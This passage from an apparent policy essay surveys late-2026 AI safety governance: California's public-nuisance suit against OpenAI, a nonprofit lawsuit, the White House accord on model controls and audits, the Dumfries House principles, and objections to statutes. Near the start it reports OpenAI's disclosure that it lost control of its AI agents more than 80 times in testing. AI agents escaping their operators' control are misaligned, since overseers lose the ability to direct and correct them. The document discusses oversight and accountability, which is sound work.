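The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, an official investigation obtained a figure that no voluntary safety report is known to have contained. Bonta complains that the rest of OpenAI's answers were largely public material and redacted messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's view that the full scale of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions.

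OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted every misled customer separately, the total could be far larger. Bonta is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies matter more than the penalties.

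Four nonprofits filed a broader case the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Much of its opening quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no realistic plan to prevent harm, so this case depends less on a specific broken promise than Bonta's does.

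These lawsuits could provide evidence on the third premise, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times has already seen emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing months before the break-in. The newspaper also reported that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded. Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To support the argument about competition, the documents would also have to show that executives hurried because of rivals.

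Consumer protection law is useful when a company breaks a commitment but poorly suited to cases where it loosens one. A company that announces it has dropped a pledge is no longer misleading anyone, so Anthropic's public explanation in February would make a case against it harder. Vague promises are also hard to prove false. Companies that promise nothing run the least risk under this law, so using it heavily could discourage them from making commitments. A statute can avoid this by imposing a duty on companies whether or not they promised anything.

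### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team with the authority to carry out those controls;
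3. an external auditor to evaluate the controls and the team;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The accord has no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Gan's model implies that the accord would not slow the race, since it does not limit speed.

The Cato Institute's Juan Londono makes the best case for the accord. He argues that outside auditors can find flaws before anyone gets hurt, while companies remain free to choose an auditor without waiting for a government licence. He also thinks the accord can have "enough teeth to punish bad actors", because the FTC could treat a failure to keep a public commitment as deception. If something went wrong, courts could use the audits to tell recklessness from an honest accident. They might eventually treat the accord as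 the standard of care even for companies that never signed it, though Londono concedes that courts would have to settle this.

The accord's wording weakens this case. The companies declare that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former foreign investment official writing in Homeland Security Newswire says government lawyers would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall" in a binding agreement, because nobody can prove such statements false. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards. The FTC would also struggle to prove the statement false, since a company that never hired an auditor could say it still believed companies should have one.

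The administration has since made the commitments more definite. After meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced the dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Step | Deadline | Wording in the White House statement |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" do it |
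| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to do it |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed to" it |
| Independent board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" do it |

Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, which brings the accord closer to Wang and colleagues' advice that each commitment should have a specific goal and evidence of success. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The accord uses its softest wording for the board committee, which is supposed to check the other commitments. The White House also issued the statement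 itself, so a regulator trying to prove deception would have a stronger case if a company had made the same promise in its own words.

The auditor's task is still unclear. As Londono describes the September text, the auditor checks whether the company has adopted the internal controls and set up the team. That would resemble the chemical industry's certification, which checked management systems and had no detectable effect on emissions. In the December statement, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models. The audits' value will depend largely on which of these tasks companies hire auditors to do, and on whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

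Londono has his own doubts about the accord. He asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the company from prosecution. Smaller companies had no part in drafting rules that may one day govern them. He also worries that the accord puts no limits on the government, which could respond to a breach with a lawsuit or with export controls that keep a model off the market. Companies cannot predict which. A statute would define the offence and the punishment in advance, so these doubts give companies themselves a reason to prefer law.

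### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit focused on UK-US relations, published ten principles for responsible AI development. The work began in September, when King Charles III brought company leaders, officials and academics together at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

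One principle requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, because caution at the frontier is common sense. Others require that AI be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people remain responsible for decisions such as whether to kill, convict or refuse medical care. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) reports that the document is not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse describes its binding force as unclear.

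These principles would be harder for an outsider to check than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which at least required a published framework by a known date. "Rigorous" testing has no agreed meaning, and the principles as reported have no deadline or reporting duty. They could still influence later rules. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles would give him a text that the leading companies have already accepted, though general values are much easier to agree on than limits.

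### Objections to statutes

A law can go out of date faster than a legislature can change it. SB 53 was less than seven months old when the most prominent AI incident of its first year occurred, and it did not cover that incident. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. One answer is to put general duties in the statute and the details in something easier to revise, as the EU does with its Code of Practice. California leaves the details to the companies, which keeps the rules current but lets companies weaken them. It also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical incident.

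Regulators also know less about frontier models than the companies do. California has begun to address this. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The federal government has testing agreements with several leading developers, and a June 2026 executive order invites companies to give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that security agencies will set a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Companies take part in both arrangements voluntarily, and officials who cannot demand information will learn mainly what companies choose to show them. Regulators' limited knowledge is therefore a reason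 to start with laws on reporting and inspection, and to be cautious about laws that prescribe technical safeguards.

If a country's fines reach domestic AI companies but not their foreign rivals, the rivals gain an advantage. The country can reduce this problem by regulating every developer that sells in its market, wherever it is based, as the EU does. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models before release. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, such a rule could restrict cheap Chinese models like DeepSeek's and Qwen, or shut them out of the American market. This would protect careful American companies from being undercut at home. It would not stop a developer abroad from training a dangerous model, and would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. Those cases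 need an international agreement, which has its own enforcement problems.

Compliance costs can also keep new companies out of the market. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, monitoring and committees needed under OpenAI's proposals for California could form a "moat" around established companies, but also that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI had warned the Governor in 2025 that new companies often cannot absorb such costs. SB 53 addresses this concern with its $500 million threshold, but the exemption lets a small company train a dangerous model with few legal duties. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that they might have to extend it to smaller developers later.

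The last objection is that state laws may not survive. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*, he also told officials to identify "onerous" state laws, withhold some broadband funding from states that have them, and consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California was preparing a new case under its own laws less than a year later. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) lists New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut among the states that had recently addressed AI safety, security or fairness. But Congress could override state laws, and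 SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Advocates reply that one federal law would be better than many state laws, and most of the leading companies' own proposals now support this. Congress has not passed one, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as deadlocked, with Trump still opposed to legislation. In October the White House gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, 120 days to recommend a form of federal oversight, so its recommendations are due at about the end of January 2027. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that it favours voluntary standards over mandatory restrictions.

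The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority, and LaCasse expects new debates on AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their proposals. On 4 December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress to act immediately and create a separate AI regulator. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
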